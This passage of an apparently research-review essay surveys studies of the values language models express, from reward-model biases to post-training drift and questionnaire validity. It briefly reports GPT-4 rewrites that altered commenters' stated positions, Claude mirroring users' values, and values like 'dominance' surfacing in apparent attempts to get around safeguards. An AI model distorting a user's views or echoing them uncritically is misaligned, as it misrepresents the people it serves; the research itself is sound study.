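The three values in the lower half of the table belong to conservation, the group that X's algorithm amplified most in the 2024 audit, so GPT-4 pushed these comments in roughly the opposite direction from X's ranking. The shift doesn't come only from the model's own tendencies, because the instructions called for "respectful, fact-based, balanced" comments, which encourages tolerance. Neither topic gave people much reason to mention pleasure or excitement.

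The rewrites also changed what some people were arguing. When GPT-4 changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, it also made their position more neutral or supportive in 91 per cent of cases. One Indian participant wrote that legalizing gay marriage would harm the country's culture, and GPT-4 changed this to say that it wouldn't necessarily cause harm. New participants compared the versions without knowing who had written them. Americans opposed to same-sex marriage chose the human comment as closer to their values 57 per cent of the time, while supporters chose the rewrite 68 per cent of the time. A model can move text towards values most people rank highly and still misrepresent the person it is writing for.

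Models express a different set of values in ordinary conversations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that required more than factual answers. They then used a Claude model to list the values expressed in the chatbot's answers. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Practical and knowledge-related values together made up more than half of all mentions.

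None of those three is a Schwartz value. Equivalents of stimulation, such as playfulness and intellectual curiosity, appear further down the list, whereas stimulation led in the feeds on X. Much of this difference comes from the work chatbots do. Almost any competent model will be professional when someone asks for help with a cover letter, whatever its training data contained.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compared three newer models in 309,815 conversations, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and Opus 4.7 towards caution and rigour, but the differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. The four scales used to compare them captured only about 15 per cent of the variation in values. According to The Decoder, Sonnet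 4.6 also did the labelling, even though it was one of the models being compared.

Models may also influence people's values without stating any. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to three commercial models temporarily moved people's priorities towards personal-focus values. The models were instructed to act as a thinking partner, withhold recommendations and leave the decision to the participant. Participants' values shifted in the same average direction even though the advice they received didn't become detectably more alike. Labelling the values in a model's answers could miss this kind of influence.

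### What each stage of training contributes

Finished models express different values from those in viral media, but pretraining may have given them similar values that later training changed. To find out, researchers compare versions of a model from different stages of training.

Some differences in values begin in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Reward models score a model's answers during post-training, and developers usually build them from an existing language model. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word in its vocabulary.

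Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did. Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, yet the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The same contrast appeared in the underlying language models before any post-training. To compare those models directly, the researchers calculated a score for each word:

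score = average of the two models' probabilities × (log of Llama's probability − log of Gemma's probability)

If Llama gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.6 and Gemma gave it 0.1, the score would be 0.35 × ln(6), or about 0.63. Multiplying by the average probability keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. Among the post-trained versions, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model. The difference again persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

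Agency overlaps with achievement and self-direction, so a slant towards success could survive in a tool meant to represent human preferences. But the slant was relative, since the ten highest-scoring words for Llama-based reward models included more communion words than agency words (an average of 3.7 against 2.3). The study didn't trace the contrast to a particular kind of text, so social media may not have contributed to it.

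Post-training can still change a model's answers quickly. *Value Drifts* tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, as they were trained. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the share of its immigration answers that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the change in the first 9 per cent of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became more supportive of immigration instead. The models were copying their examples, since 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

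Further training on two popular sets of preference data changed these positions very little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style. Some training methods moved the models much further when they used pairs of answers made to take opposite sides. This suggests that likes could teach a model values when the popular and unpopular posts express different values. Pairing a popular joke with an unpopular one may only teach the model to be funnier. Pairing a popular boast with an unpopular post about visiting a sick friend gives the model a much clearer signal to favour achievement over caring. But *Value Drifts* measured positions on public issues and didn't test the Schwartz values.

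*RoleConflictBench* compares the open model OLMo 2 at different stages of training. In family dilemmas, the base version relied on benevolence 37 per cent of the time, rising to 64 per cent after training on example answers and 83 per cent in the finished model. Post-training therefore made this model look much more caring, but the base model's distinctive tendency was towards conformity, not stimulation or hedonism.

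The effects of post-training also vary between model families, so post-training does not reliably make models more caring or more human. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and finished models on conflicts between personal preferences and cultural norms. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards allowing personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following norms. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, post-training moved Qwen's answers almost directly towards the human average but sent early Llama models in a rather different direction.

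### Replaced or only covered up

Post-training might replace the values a model absorbed from media, or it might hide them until role-play, further training or a long conversation brings them back. If it hides values from viral media, these conditions should bring back stimulation, hedonism and achievement more easily than other values.

The durable differences between reward models show that some traces of pretraining survive. Safety training also has gaps. Huang and colleagues found values such as "dominance" and "amorality" in a tiny fraction of Claude's conversations, often in tasks that looked like attempts to get around its safeguards. Further training on tweets sharply raised one Llama model's psychopathy score, though the Qwen models either barely changed or improved. These findings support the idea that post-training can fail or wear off, but they don't show models returning to the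 particular values common in viral posts.

Other results fit the idea less well. If the base version of OLMo 2 had absorbed a strong taste for pleasure or excitement, that taste should have been visible before post-training could hide it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* tested models in scenarios of increasing economic, social or physical pressure. Stimulation, hedonism and achievement weakened under high pressure. The models may only have been playing their parts sensibly, because a person who can't pay the rent would also give excitement a lower priority.

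Role-play is generally weak evidence of a model's values, because a capable model can play a stuntman or a monk on request. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) therefore distinguishes a model's intrinsic values from those it expresses when prompted. The ease with which prompts raise each value is more informative. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, prompts shifted scores for stimulation about two and a half times as far as scores for tradition in both small models tested. This is consistent with a hidden taste for excitement, but it could also reflect how coarsely the study measured stimulation.

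Long conversations are also harder to interpret because models repeat what users say. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed one of the user's own values in about 20 per cent of the exchanges where it supported those values. If Claude becomes more enthusiastic about danger after an hour of talking with a skydiver, it may be copying the skydiver rather than reverting to values it learned in pretraining.

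Researchers could separate the two explanations by pretraining one model with viral posts and another without them, giving both the same post-training, and then training both on a small amount of neutral text. If post-training merely hid the posts' influence, only the first model should drift back towards stimulation or achievement.

### Whether human questionnaires suit models

The tests may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. Like the 57-item version, it asks respondents how similar they are to other people. A chatbot may answer that it is unlike someone who loves good food simply because it doesn't eat, but it might still plan a very indulgent holiday for a user. Huang and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about a model's properties or behaviour from a score for "valuing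 hedonism".

The scores do have some meaning, though. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five values from models' own language and correlated them with the Schwartz values across models. Risk-taking correlated positively with stimulation (0.58) and hedonism (0.49) and strongly negatively with security (−0.78), an opposition that Schwartz's theory predicts. But the fifth value, rationality, had no correlation above 0.5 with any Schwartz value, so the human list leaves out a way in which models differ.

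Models' answers also seem fairly stable when only the wording changes. Moore, Deshpande and Yang tested several large models on 8,000 questions in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, question formats and translations. Changing the described situation has more effect. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, it influenced power, stimulation and hedonism the most and hardly affected benevolence and universalism. The first three are the values most often associated with viral content, so a single questionnaire is a particularly poor guide to them.

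Consistent answers may still fail to predict behaviour. Most models in *Value Portrait* put benevolence near the top, but in Chen and colleagues' dilemmas, models chose against connection more often than any other value. The studies tested different models and defined the values differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Nair and Wang raise a related problem in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*: evaluations often use short answers, while people usually ask chatbots for long ones.

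A better test would measure answers and behaviour in the same model. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) combines the 40-item questionnaire with five measures of behaviour, including a game in which players weigh their own gain against contributing to others. People who value benevolence more tend to give more. If models with higher benevolence scores don't, their scores are better evidence of how they describe themselves than of how they behave.

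### What models think people value

A model could put benevolence first in its own answers and still describe people as thrill-seekers. This mismatch would matter to a company that uses a model to predict what customers want, or to a researcher who uses one in place of survey respondents. No published study appears to have asked models to estimate how people rank the Schwartz values and then checked whether their errors match the values shown in online content.

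The closest evidence is that several general-purpose models overcounted hedonism and stimulation in TikTok videos. A model that misreads the values a video expresses may also misjudge the people who watch it, but reading videos and judging people are separate skills.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* gives another reason to be cautious about using models as substitutes for people. Answers from 11 of 21 models varied less than people's answers within any one country. But the researchers didn't ask the models to imitate typical people, so the study doesn't show whether they could.

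A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could ask a model to complete the 57-item questionnaire as a typical person in each of the 49 groups in the latest international survey, then calculate an error for each value:

error = model's estimate − average answer in the survey

A model that overestimates how much people value stimulation may not have learned this from viral posts, because films, adverts and novels are also full of excitement. Researchers should compare the model's errors across all nineteen values with how over-represented each value is in popular posts, and then with how over-represented it is in films and books. Social media would be the more likely source if the errors matched the pattern in popular posts much better, especially if the errors were smaller in a model trained without those posts.
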